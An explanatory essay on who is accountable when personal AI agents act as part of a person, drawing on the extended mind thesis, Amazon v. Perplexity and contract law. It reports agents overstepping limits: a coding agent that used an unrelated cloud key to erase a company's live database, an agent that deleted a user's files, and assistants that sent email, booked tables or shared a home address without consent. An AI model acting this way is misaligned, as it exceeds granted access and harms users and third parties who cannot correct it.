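# Human-AI Hybrid Agents: Who Is Accountable When an AI Acts as Part of a Person

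## What the person and the AI share, and what stays separate

A human-AI hybrid agent is a person and an AI system so closely joined that they act under one identity, with shared memory and hardware. When the pair sends an email, it comes from the person's address, draws on records of the person's life and may leave from the person's own laptop. The recipient usually cannot tell whether the person or the AI wrote it. But the two do not share everything. The AI's model runs on weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. In most consumer products, the provider (the company that makes, hosts or updates the model) sets these weights and can replace them overnight. An outsider therefore controls part of the pair, which is a major reason it is hard to decide who should be accountable when the pair does harm.

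The AI half is usually what the industry calls an agent. Mozilla AI's blog post *The Future of AI is Personal* defines agents as language models with access to tools and a loop that keeps them working towards a goal. The person an agent acts for is its principal. Personal agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse for American adults on September 8. Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots. On December 2, it released Dots in Europe and opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A startup, Instinct, sells a similar assistant.

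At launch, OpenAI described Dots as "an extension of you" (quoted in Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). The phrase is marketing, but it resembles a serious philosophical view, the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the skull can be parts of a person's mind. Dots are only partly hybrid. Each dot has its own cloud computer and works in the background within boundaries the user sets, which seems more like a separate colleague than a part of the user. A person and an AI can be joined to different degrees, and a product can share a lot of one thing with its user, such as accounts, and little of another.

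### Identity

A person and an assistant share an identity when other people and machines attribute the assistant's actions to the person because the assistant uses the person's name, account, voice or signature.

An AI most often acts as a person through that person's accounts. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that ChatGPT can read the screen, click and type, and can fill out a form on a site where the user has already signed in. The form then arrives through the same session as if the user had filled it out. An AI with access to someone's email account can also use their name and signature. In the summer of 2026, Instinct sent an email on behalf of the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without consulting her. Miriam Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, retells the episode from TechCrunch in *EqualAI CEO* (2026). Stanton called the email innocuous, but as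 far as the recipient could tell, she had written it. Voice is shared less fully so far. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can phone customer service for its user, which is a weaker form of sharing than phoning in the user's voice.

A person's account with an AI provider can also identify them to other services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help pages describe "Sign in with ChatGPT", which lets people use their ChatGPT identity to sign in to other companies' applications.

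The assistant can do all this without holding the person's secrets. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Muse uses surrogate tokens, codes that stand in for passwords and payment details, so the main agent never handles the originals. This protects the user against theft, but the person at the other end still gets a message or an order in the user's name. Some businesses object to this. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse's shopping attempts, saying the agent failed to identify itself properly.

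### Memory

Persistent memory is the set of records an AI system keeps between sessions and uses when it next acts. Some of these records are the person's own material. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes for August 20, 2026 describe a plugin for newer Macs that can read and search the user's iMessage and text conversations and prepare or send messages. Another feature, ChatGPT Record, captures and summarises meetings and voice notes.

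The rest consists of inferences about the person, which are what most people in the field mean by an agent's memories. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, describe them as typically separate conclusions about the user, which the system stores in ordinary language and consults in later tasks. Their example is a user who tends to visit the pub after a day with more than three hours of meetings. An agent correctly infers this habit but misses that the user wants to drink less, so it starts reserving a table whenever the calendar is full.

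It matters who writes these entries, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how that has changed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, the system saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. The 2026 version builds the whole memory system on that process and also updates old entries, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. OpenAI made the change because old entries went stale, which is a real fault in a memory. But the change also means that an entry the user never wrote, requested or noticed can affect what the assistant does months later. If the entry is false, the model is still given it again as part of the record.

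### Hardware

Shared hardware is any device through which both the person and the assistant act. TechSpot reports that OpenAI lets users give a dot access to their own laptop. On a phone, people can reach Muse through its own app or WhatsApp, and Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that some personal agents also report the phone's notifications. Wearables include Meta's AI glasses, and Muse was coming to them in September, according to Shanklin (2026) in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*. Brain implants join the person and the assistant most closely. In trials, paralysed people with implants such as Neuralink's move a cursor by intending to, and AI assistance can help turn the signal into an action.

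An AI agent with access to a person's device can damage what is on it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) cites the case of Summer Yue, a Meta employee who posted that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

Much of the system, however, is in a data centre. Muse runs there on a dedicated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which holds both the agent and the user's data. SiliconANGLE reports that Meta plans a "Confidential VM" for which users would hold the security keys and which no one else, including Meta, could access. This implies that Meta can access the current version.

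### Weights, and the software that joins the parts

A model's weights are the same for everyone who uses it. An assistant seems to belong to one particular person mostly because of its memory, along with the software that connects the memory, model and accounts. Engineers call that software the harness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats the harness as one layer of an agent, alongside the model, the guardrails and the tools, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

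The harness starts running when triggered by an event, such as a message from the user, an incoming email, or a scheduled time. It collects the relevant memory entries and puts them and the new input into the text that the model receives. The model returns text that may include a request to use a tool, such as one for sending email. The harness checks the request against the user's permissions, carries it out through the user's accounts, and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the task is over, and the system may then add new entries to memory.

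Put as a formula, with W for the weights, M for the memory, x for the new input and a for the action:

a = f(W, M, x)

The same email x can lead to a different action if the memory M has changed, or if the provider has changed the weights W while M stayed the same. There is usually some randomness in f as well. Because the model helps to write M, a mistake it made with old weights can remain in M after the provider replaces them.

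The weights behind an assistant change routinely. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which many users had grown attached to, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells users that earlier conversations, including what they have shared about their interests and goals, can carry over to newer models, though tone and style may differ. Dots went on sale with GPT-6 Astra in September, and by November, Forlini reports, OpenAI was routing different tasks to different and cheaper models. A user may think of all this as one continuous assistant. The continuity is real, but it consists of the memory, the name and the accounts.

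The harness also holds permissions. Meta lets users limit what Muse may do to a particular task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios. Its executives also worried that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user authorised earlier. That earlier authorisation is a standing permission, which covers future acts of a certain kind without a new request each time. OpenAI requires approval for purchases by a dot and limits research that a dot starts unprompted to read-only tools.

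### Who can read, change and delete each part

For someone who uses a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT or Muse, the powers divide roughly as follows.

| Part | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can delete it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The person; the company behind each account; the assistant, as far as the person has connected it | The person and the account companies; with Dots, password changes stay with the person | The person can disconnect or close an account; the account company can close it or block the assistant |
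| Memory | The assistant; the provider, which stores it; the person, partly through a summary that may omit details | The person, by correcting entries; the assistant, which revises them in the background | The person, source by source; the provider |
| Hardware | The person; the assistant, where it has access; the provider, on its own cloud machines | The person; the device maker, through updates; the assistant, where it has access | The person can wipe a laptop, phone or glasses; a surgeon has to remove an implant; the provider can shut down a cloud machine |
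| Weights | The provider | The provider | The provider; the person can only stop using the model |

The memory row in the table simplifies how deletion works. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copy in the memory summary, the file library or a connected app. OpenAI may then keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Practice can also fall short of the rules. Vogel passes on reports that one tester of Instinct could not get his data deleted, and that another received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected her account.

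On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models, unless the user turns that setting off. Whatever the model learns from them is stored in its weights, where the user can't delete it.

The bottom row is different for people who run a model with downloadable weights on their own machine, which is not how Muse and Dots work. These people can keep the weights fixed for as long as they like or change them. They would then also be responsible for any update, and some of the puzzles about providers would no longer arise.

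### Four senses of "responsible"

Arguments about AI often go wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. A driver who has an unforeseeable seizure and hits a cyclist is causally responsible for the injury, and so is a patch of ice that sends a car off the road. Moral responsibility means being a proper target of blame or praise. This driver is not morally responsible for the injury, and ice is never morally responsible for anything.

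Someone is accountable for an act if others can ask them to explain it and can make them bear its consequences. A government minister may be accountable, because of their position, for a department's blunder that they hadn't heard of beforehand. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm, and it can exist without moral fault. In many legal systems, an employer must pay for damage that an employee does at work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised them. Vogel writes that California law now stops companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This removes a defence in court, but it does not establish whether the AI did act autonomously or who deserves blame.

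Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. Both go back to Aristotle, who excused people who act under compulsion or from ignorance. The control condition requires that the agent could guide the act by reasons, including by recognising a good reason to hold back and then holding back. The knowledge condition requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what the act was and what it risked.

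The "should have known" standard keeps people from escaping blame by never looking. Control can also be traced back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash but did have it when they started drinking, and most people locate the fault there. With a personal agent, the earlier moment would be when the user connected their email account or granted a standing permission. It is hard to say how much the user could foresee at that point if the assistant's weights may change a month later.

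### An invented case: Ana and the contractor

The following case is invented. Ana works for herself. She has an AI assistant that runs on her laptop and glasses, signs in to her accounts as her, and holds six years of her messages. She has given it standing permission to handle routine client messages without asking her. One evening the provider updates the model. That night, while Ana is asleep, the assistant messages one of her clients in her name, falsely accusing a contractor of billing for work he did not do. The assistant relied on an entry it had written in its own memory. The client believes the message, and the contractor loses 10,000 euros of work.

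The case deliberately leaves three questions open: whether Ana had a chance to see the false entry, whether the old weights would have produced the same message from the same memory, and whether an accusation against a third party counts as a "routine message". The second question could in principle be answered by running the old and new models several times on the same memory and input and comparing the outputs. But only the provider has both sets of weights, so neither Ana nor the contractor could run this test.

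Most of what this scenario requires was on sale by December 2026: access to private messages, memory entries that the system writes for itself, standing permissions, and models that change underneath a continuing memory. The six years are less realistic, since ChatGPT's memory feature dates only from April 2024, although an assistant with access to someone's message archive can draw on messages from long before it existed. It is even less plausible that the message would be sent while the person slept. Mathrubhumi reports that a second agent called Sentinel halts Muse before high-risk actions, including sending email. If that check worked, the message would have waited until morning. Axios, however, reports that lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them, so the message could have gone out overnight if the software classed a reply to a client as low-risk.

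The real incidents that journalists have described so far have been smaller. TechSpot reports that Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace and invited the stranger over. Another investor, Jason Yeh, asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and he ended up with a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel also cites a public record from the security firm Manifold, which counted 59 incidents with agents between July 2025 and October 2026. Half of them took 70 days or more to come to light, and security controls detected only 11. A count of disclosed incidents can't show how common such failures are, but the delay suggests that Ana might not find out about her message for a long time.

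Ana granted the permission, the provider changed the weights, the model produced both the entry and the message, and the client acted without checking, so all four share causal responsibility. Who made the accusation is a different question, with four main answers. The simplest is that Ana did, because the assistant is her instrument or even a part of her, and what it sends in her name is her act. Another is that the model is a separate agent, which acted on Ana's behalf roughly as an employee might. A less familiar view treats Ana and the assistant together as one responsible agent, much as people hold a firm responsible over and above its staff. The bleakest view is that there is a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to answer for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for doing so, and no one is responsible for at least part of what happened to the contractor.

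## The view that the person is the one who acts

People who think that Ana herself accused the contractor may have either of two reasons, which are easily confused. One is that the assistant is part of Ana, so its messages are hers in the same way as anything her own memory prompts her to write. The other is that the assistant is separate from Ana but is only a tool, which she uses to accuse people as she might use a typewriter. The first claim comes from the philosophy of mind, while judges and legislators have mostly developed the second. Someone can reject everything philosophers have written about extended minds and still hold that Ana sent the message.

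### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that a device can be part of a mind comes from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*. To check whether a falling block fits a gap in the computer game Tetris, a player can rotate the block in the imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether the block fits, not just to place it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that does the rotation as fast as the computer. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, so it seems arbitrary to exclude it because it is outside the skull.

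Philosophers call the general rule behind this the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that everyone would recognise as part of that person's thinking if it happened inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend their argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, who once wrote "51st Street"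 by mistake and so walks to the wrong place. His brain is the same as Otto's, but he has a different belief because his notebook contains a different address.

Clark and Chalmers set conditions for when something a person uses counts as part of their mind. Gertler lists four in *The Narrow Mind*: the notebook is consistently available, its information is easy to get at, Otto automatically endorses what he finds there, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the last condition, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, and later writers usually work with the other three.

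The original paper has little to do with blame, but its consequences for blame are easy to see. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink imagine a recruiter called Janet who relies on an AI system to assess candidates, so heavily that it meets the conditions. The system turns out to discriminate by sex or ethnicity. If it only influences Janet from outside, attention falls on the developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, her own cognition produced the biased decisions, and people normally answer for what their cognition produces. Whether an AI is part of someone's mind would also affect who may inspect it.

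### Ana's assistant against the criteria

Ana's assistant does well on constant availability. It is on her laptop and her glasses, and occasional outages don't matter much, since Clark and Chalmers point out that the brain also temporarily loses capacities during sleep or drunkenness. But the model available on Tuesday may not be the one that was available on Monday. Gertler describes someone secretly swapping Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy that has one address changed. The copy is not part of Otto's mind, because it hasn't been there long enough. The model that wrote to Ana's client had been in place for only a few hours, although the archive of messages it interpreted had had six years to become part of her, if anything of the kind is possible.

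Whether there is easy access depends on whose access is meant. Ana can get an answer out of six years of messages in seconds. But while Otto can read every page of his notebook, Ana may never have seen the false entry, even though the assistant could retrieve it at any time. The memory summaries that providers offer can omit details.

Automatic trust is a harder condition for Ana to meet than it seems, even though she lets the assistant write to clients without checking. Otto reads an entry and believes it, but Ana didn't read anything. She trusts the assistant to act for her, as people trust employees and accountants without making them part of themselves. If woken at midnight and asked whether the contractor had overbilled, she would probably have said that she had no idea. Her case would be closer to Otto's if, on being shown the entry, she would have accepted it at once as something she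 knew.

The condition about past endorsement fails outright because the assistant wrote the entry, whereas even Twin Otto wrote down his own mistake. Someone who drops this condition, as Clark and Chalmers were half inclined to do, has to accept the strange conclusion that Ana believed the contractor was a cheat before she had ever thought about it, because of a note she had never seen. It would follow that the message expressed her sincere opinion.

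So some parts of the assistant could count as part of Ana even if others do not. The archive of her own messages is quite like Otto's notebook, the entries the assistant wrote are less like it, and the weights are hardly like it at all.

Clark (2025) has since applied his general outlook to generative AI. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* argues that building hybrid thinking systems, which fluidly take in non-biological resources, is basic to human nature, and that recognising this should change how people think about the technology's threats and promises. This usefully corrects the idea that a mind working with a chatbot must be diminished or unnatural. But it helps little with Ana's case, because it concerns how people think, and she wasn't thinking with the assistant on the night in question. In all the central examples of 1998, the person takes the final action, as when the player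 places the block or Otto walks to the museum, whereas Ana was asleep both when the process began and when it ended.

### An extended agent or a pair of agents

In *AI Extenders* (2019), José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold define a cognitive extender as something external, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person and enables or improves their thinking, with all of the benefit lost when the extender is removed. Sometimes losing the extender leaves the person worse off than before they had it, as when a driver who has used satellite navigation for years finds the way less well without it than before ever owning it.

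If A is a person and E is a device, A[E] is an extended agent in which the device is part of the person. There is only one agent, and whatever A[E] does, A does. A+E is a collective of two agents who work together, and it remains an open question which of them did what. E can be part of A only if it is not autonomous. A driver and a navigation system that suggests turns form an extended agent, A[E]. A passenger and a self-driving taxi form a collective, A+E, even though the passenger chose the destination.

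Running unattended can't be enough to make a model that plans while its user sleeps autonomous, because an alarm clock and the sleeper's own brain also run unattended. What the device decides for itself seems more important. An alarm clock rings at the time its owner set. Ana had decided only that routine messages should get an answer. The assistant decided that this message was routine, that the contractor was relevant to it, that the entry in memory was good enough to repeat, and what words to use.

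Another simple test reverses the one in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition, which takes away the device to see what the person loses. The reversed test takes away the person to see what the device still does. Otto's notebook does nothing if he spends a month in hospital without it, but if Ana spends a month in hospital, her assistant goes on answering her clients, and some of them may not notice she is away. On that test, the assistant was autonomous when it sent the message, and Ana and the assistant were A+E.

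All of the assistant's goals come from Ana, and it would have done nothing without her permission. A defender of the extended view could point to this in reply, but an employee's assignments also come from the employer, and nobody infers that the employee is part of the employer's mind.

The answer can change within a day, even with the same software. When Ana asks for three versions of an awkward sentence, reads them and picks one, the assistant is about as autonomous as a thesaurus, and A[E] describes the situation well. (An extender of this kind may still weaken a person's agency, but that is a separate problem.) So we can't tell from the product alone whether it is an extension of its user. OpenAI's slogan for Dots could be true of a dot at four in the afternoon but not at four in the morning.

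### Does being part of a person make the act theirs?

A common objection to the extended mind thesis is that it counts too many things as part of the mind. If reliance and trust are enough, then a person's mind may include their phone, their spouse and much of the internet. Clark and Chalmers accept some of these implications. Gertler quotes them as allowing that the mind of someone unusually trusting and reliant on computers might extend to the internet.

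In Gertler's own, more extreme example, an evil demon controls the thoughts of a woman called Elsa. The demon is always there, its messages need no decoding, and Elsa can't help accepting them. It can also meet the condition about past endorsement, because Elsa once thought it was benevolent and gave it full authority to decide what she should believe. By the criteria, the demon is part of Elsa's mind. But when Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the demon is exactly the sort of thing she is wondering about.

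Ana's standing permission is a much milder version of Elsa's carte blanche. Clark and Chalmers could accept, as Gertler expects, that the demon is part of Elsa. But then being part of someone's mind no longer tells us much about responsibility, since few people would blame Elsa for every thought the demon gives her. Alternatively, they could insist that she must have endorsed each belief individually, which would exclude both the demon and the entry about the contractor.

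Another of Gertler's examples is even closer to a personal agent. Otto programs a robot with the information in his notebook, which guides its movements. If that information is part of Otto's mind, and can produce behaviour without passing through his conscious thoughts, then the robot's movements seem to be Otto's behaviour. Gertler finds this absurd and concludes that only conscious, occurrent states belong to the self in the strict sense. On that view, the overnight message is no more Ana's behaviour than the robot's movements are Otto's. It also implies that Inga's ordinary memories are mental only in a derivative sense, which is hard to believe, and Clark and Chalmers call positions like this extreme. Embedded cognition avoids both extremes by holding that outside resources influence a mind without being part of it. Clowes and colleagues suggest that this view may make responsibility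 easier to assign.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, and the assistant is as much a part of Ana as her neurons are, it doesn't follow that she is responsible for the message, because people aren't responsible for everything their neurons do. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove across Toronto and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992. Under the parity principle, we must treat the assistant as we would treat a process in Ana's head that did the same job. If such a process wrote to a client while she slept, she would have an excuse.

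The obvious reply is that Parks didn't arrange to sleepwalk, whereas Ana deliberately arranged for the assistant to write to people at night. That seems right, and it is why most people would be less forgiving of her. But this reply relies on her earlier decision, which would matter just as much if the assistant were a separate gadget. It doesn't depend on the claim that the assistant is part of her. If Ana is the one who acted, the better reason is that she was using a tool.

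### Amazon v. Perplexity

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided in August 2026, an American appeals court considered who acts when software acts for a user. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser named Comet, with an optional AI feature that the court calls the Assistant. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains how the Assistant works, which decided the case. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of what the user's browser is displaying and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers analyse the screenshots and send back instructions for navigating the site, which the browser on the user's computer carries out. Only this browser communicates with Amazon, never Perplexity's servers.

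Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity also declined to label the browser's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and thereby obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

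On March 9, 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon until the case ended. The court thought Amazon would probably win, because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and users' permission didn't change that. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it the following week.

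On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The district court had focused on whether Amazon gave permission. The appeals judges addressed the prior question of whether the Assistant, Perplexity or the user was doing the accessing.

The judges ruled out the Assistant because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and they read "whoever" as meaning a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The definition they cite covers companies, partnerships and societies as well as individuals, but not the Assistant, so being a person in this sense doesn't depend on having a mind.

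Perplexity is on the list because it is a company, so the judges needed a different reason to rule it out. As Cooley explains, they took "access" to mean entering a computer system itself, and Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. This also let them distinguish an older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable after it caused messages to go out on Facebook. That company's own systems had interacted with Facebook directly. On this reading, the user was the one who entered Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

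Under Amazon's reading of the law, using an AI agent on a website that forbids it is hacking. The judges also worried that this reading might mean ordinary customers are committing a crime when they ask a browser to shop for them. Under the rule of lenity, American courts are supposed to interpret an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor.

Groups that defend users' rights online welcomed the ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had filed a brief on Perplexity's side, called it right both legally and technically. A lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute called it "a win for user control". The groups worried that websites could otherwise use hacking law to decide what software people may use with their own accounts. But whoever controls an act is also the obvious one to blame for it. In a comment published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman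 asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now try to bring claims against them.

### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling is weaker support for the tool view than the phrase "a tool, not a person" suggests, and the judges explicitly limited it. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and decided only what "access" means in the hacking statutes, on the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law, which deals with wrongful harm and would cover a false accusation. Because the appeal was about a preliminary injunction, they were also judging only who was likely to win.

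The technical facts could easily have been different. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for another result if an AI company exercises more control over its agent or if its servers communicate with the website directly. Muse and Dots have their own computers in the cloud, so they can visit a shop without the request passing through anything the user owns. The argument that cleared Perplexity may therefore not be available to Meta or OpenAI. Ana's assistant runs on her laptop, which makes her case more like Comet's. But it would be odd if the question of who accused the contractor depended on which computer sent the message, though it is much less odd for a court to consider this when the charge is breaking into a computer system.

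Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges as finding that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on direction from the user and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. That supports calling it a tool, but doesn't show that it is only the user's tool, since Perplexity directs it too. Someone who asks for printer paper without naming a shop, for example, has left the choice of Amazon to software that Perplexity runs. Goldman thinks the opinion invites courts to look closely at what providers do to help their users, and that a provider who crosses some still undefined line will become the one who legally acts.

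Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on September 21. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that server evidence contradicted. The August ruling depends heavily on which machine communicates with which, so this factual dispute could matter a great deal. News outlets had reported no decision on the new complaint by early December.

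The Ninth Circuit had said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. When Amazon began blocking Muse that same September weekend, Muse's users saw a notice that continued access by the agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Meta had not agreed to those conditions as a shopper, so the notice makes most sense if the agent's visit is something the customer does, or at least answers for. Amazon's view on this point is close to that of the court that ruled against it.

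### Contracts made by software

Contract law settled a version of this question long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, is in force in every American state except New York, which has its own statute. It defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each one. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

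That proviso leaves open when a program's action is attributable to someone. Under UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat what a person's electronic agent does as the person's act. They base this on the tool view, that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

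Under these rules, if Ana's assistant orders 40 boxes of printer paper overnight, she can't get out of the purchase just because she was asleep. UETA does let an individual undo certain errors that the individual made in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 40 instead of 4 on a site that offered no chance to correct it. But this rule doesn't clearly cover an error made by a person's own electronic agent.

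These rules fit some personal agents better than others. When Instinct booked the investor Jason Yeh a table, it did something he had not asked for. If a human assistant had done that, a court would have looked at what authority the assistant had or appeared to have. A law that treats software as a tool has no natural place for that question, because tools don't have authority. UETA's 1999 comments mention that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that can learn from experience and act autonomously, not just automatically, and they leave it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happens.

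UETA and E-SIGN don't cover the accusation against the contractor, because they are about transactions. They can require Ana to pay for the paper, but they don't make her the author of a false statement about a third party. They do provide a precedent, since American law has bound people by the acts of programs they weren't watching for more than 25 years, and this has worked well enough for commerce. Such a rule is easier to accept in contracts because the other side needs to know whom it is dealing with, the sums are usually limited, and nobody has to think that the buyer did anything wrong.

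### Acts the user did not foresee

The most serious objection to the tool view is that Ana didn't understand her assistant the way people understand their tools. A carpenter knows what a saw will do, but Ana could not have predicted the message. She might have watched the assistant handle client messages perfectly for a year, so blaming her for this one looks like blaming her for bad luck.

Part of the answer is that Ana only had to be able to foresee this general kind of error, not this sentence about this contractor, just as the carpenter doesn't need to predict each cut. Anyone who uses these systems has reason to know that they sometimes confidently state falsehoods, and an assistant that writes to clients about work will sooner or later mention the people who do it. She could have had drafts wait for her approval. The contractor didn't choose the assistant, got nothing from it, and had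 no way to protect himself. If one of the two has to bear the loss, it seems fairer that Ana should.

This is a good argument that Ana should pay, but a weaker one that she is to blame, and it gets weaker the more the tool changes. Experience with a tool is useful only if the tool stays the same. The provider replaced the model in the evening, so Ana's year of good experience was with a different set of weights, and she may not have known about the change. If a manufacturer altered a car's brakes overnight through a software update and the driver hit a pedestrian the next morning, most people would say that the driver hit the pedestrian but the manufacturer was at fault. They would feel differently about a driver who had ignored a warning light.

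So calling the assistant a tool doesn't place all the responsibility on the user. In the example of Janet and the biased recruitment system, Clowes and colleagues thought that treating the AI as a mere tool would draw attention to its developer. The Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant as a tool and focused on the user. Clowes and colleagues were asking about a fault in the tool, while the court was asking who was using it, so both answers can be right in the same case. People who run a model with fixed weights on their own machine are in or near the carpenter's position, and have less of an excuse when the model surprises them.

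Another reply is that the law already does not require foresight in many areas, such as contracts made by electronic agents. That is correct, but it shows only that a society can make users liable. Whether Ana did something wrong still depends on the knowledge condition, and a rule that holds her liable for the paper regardless of what she knew does not satisfy that condition.

### What this view implies for Ana

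On the view that the person acts, Ana accused the contractor, using the assistant as a tool. It doesn't matter that she was asleep or that the client didn't know about the assistant. She has to explain what happened, withdraw the accusation and tell the client that it was false. Telling the contractor that the software did it isn't enough, and she is the first person he should ask for his 10,000 euros.

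It is less certain that a court would make Ana pay. In the United States, for instance, a private person suing for defamation has to prove at least negligence, so they would have to show that Ana was careless, not just that the message was hers. How much blame she deserves depends on similar facts. If the entry was in a summary that she could have read but never opened, she should have known about it, and much of the fault is hers. If the assistant kept the entry where she couldn't find it, her only possible mistake was giving the permission. That mistake looks more serious if she gave broad permission without thinking about third parties, and slight if any sensible person would have taken "routine client messages" to exclude an accusation of fraud.

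The provider's responsibility is considered afterwards, much as the brake maker's is. If the update caused the message, Ana has a grievance against the company and perhaps a claim for what she paid the contractor. To prove her case, she would need the company to compare the old model with the new one.

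## The view that the model is a separate agent

If Ana had employed a human assistant who sent the same message overnight, most people would think that the assistant, not Ana, had accused the contractor. They would then ask how far Ana was responsible for the accusation. The separate-agent view treats an AI assistant the same way. Ana is a principal and the AI is her delegate, and she can be responsible for the accusation even though the AI made it.

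### Decisions nobody reviewed

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the fullest defence of this view in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a user who asks an AI to organise a poetry reading. The AI picks the venue, decides whom to invite and resolves scheduling conflicts, and if it does the job well, the user never thinks about any of this. No human made these choices, which depend on facts about the venue and the guests. They conclude that the simplest description is that the AI made the decisions.

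AI agents also set themselves intermediate goals, and some of these are bad. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) describes a coding agent that ran into a credentials problem in April 2026 while working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent tried to solve the problem without asking anyone. It found a key to the company's cloud hosting in an unrelated file and used it to erase the storage containing the live database. Brinsa uses the incident to warn against talking about software as if it were a disobedient employee, because such talk lets companies avoid responsibility. But employers are routinely held responsible for disobedient employees, so a company is not excused just because something other than the company acted.

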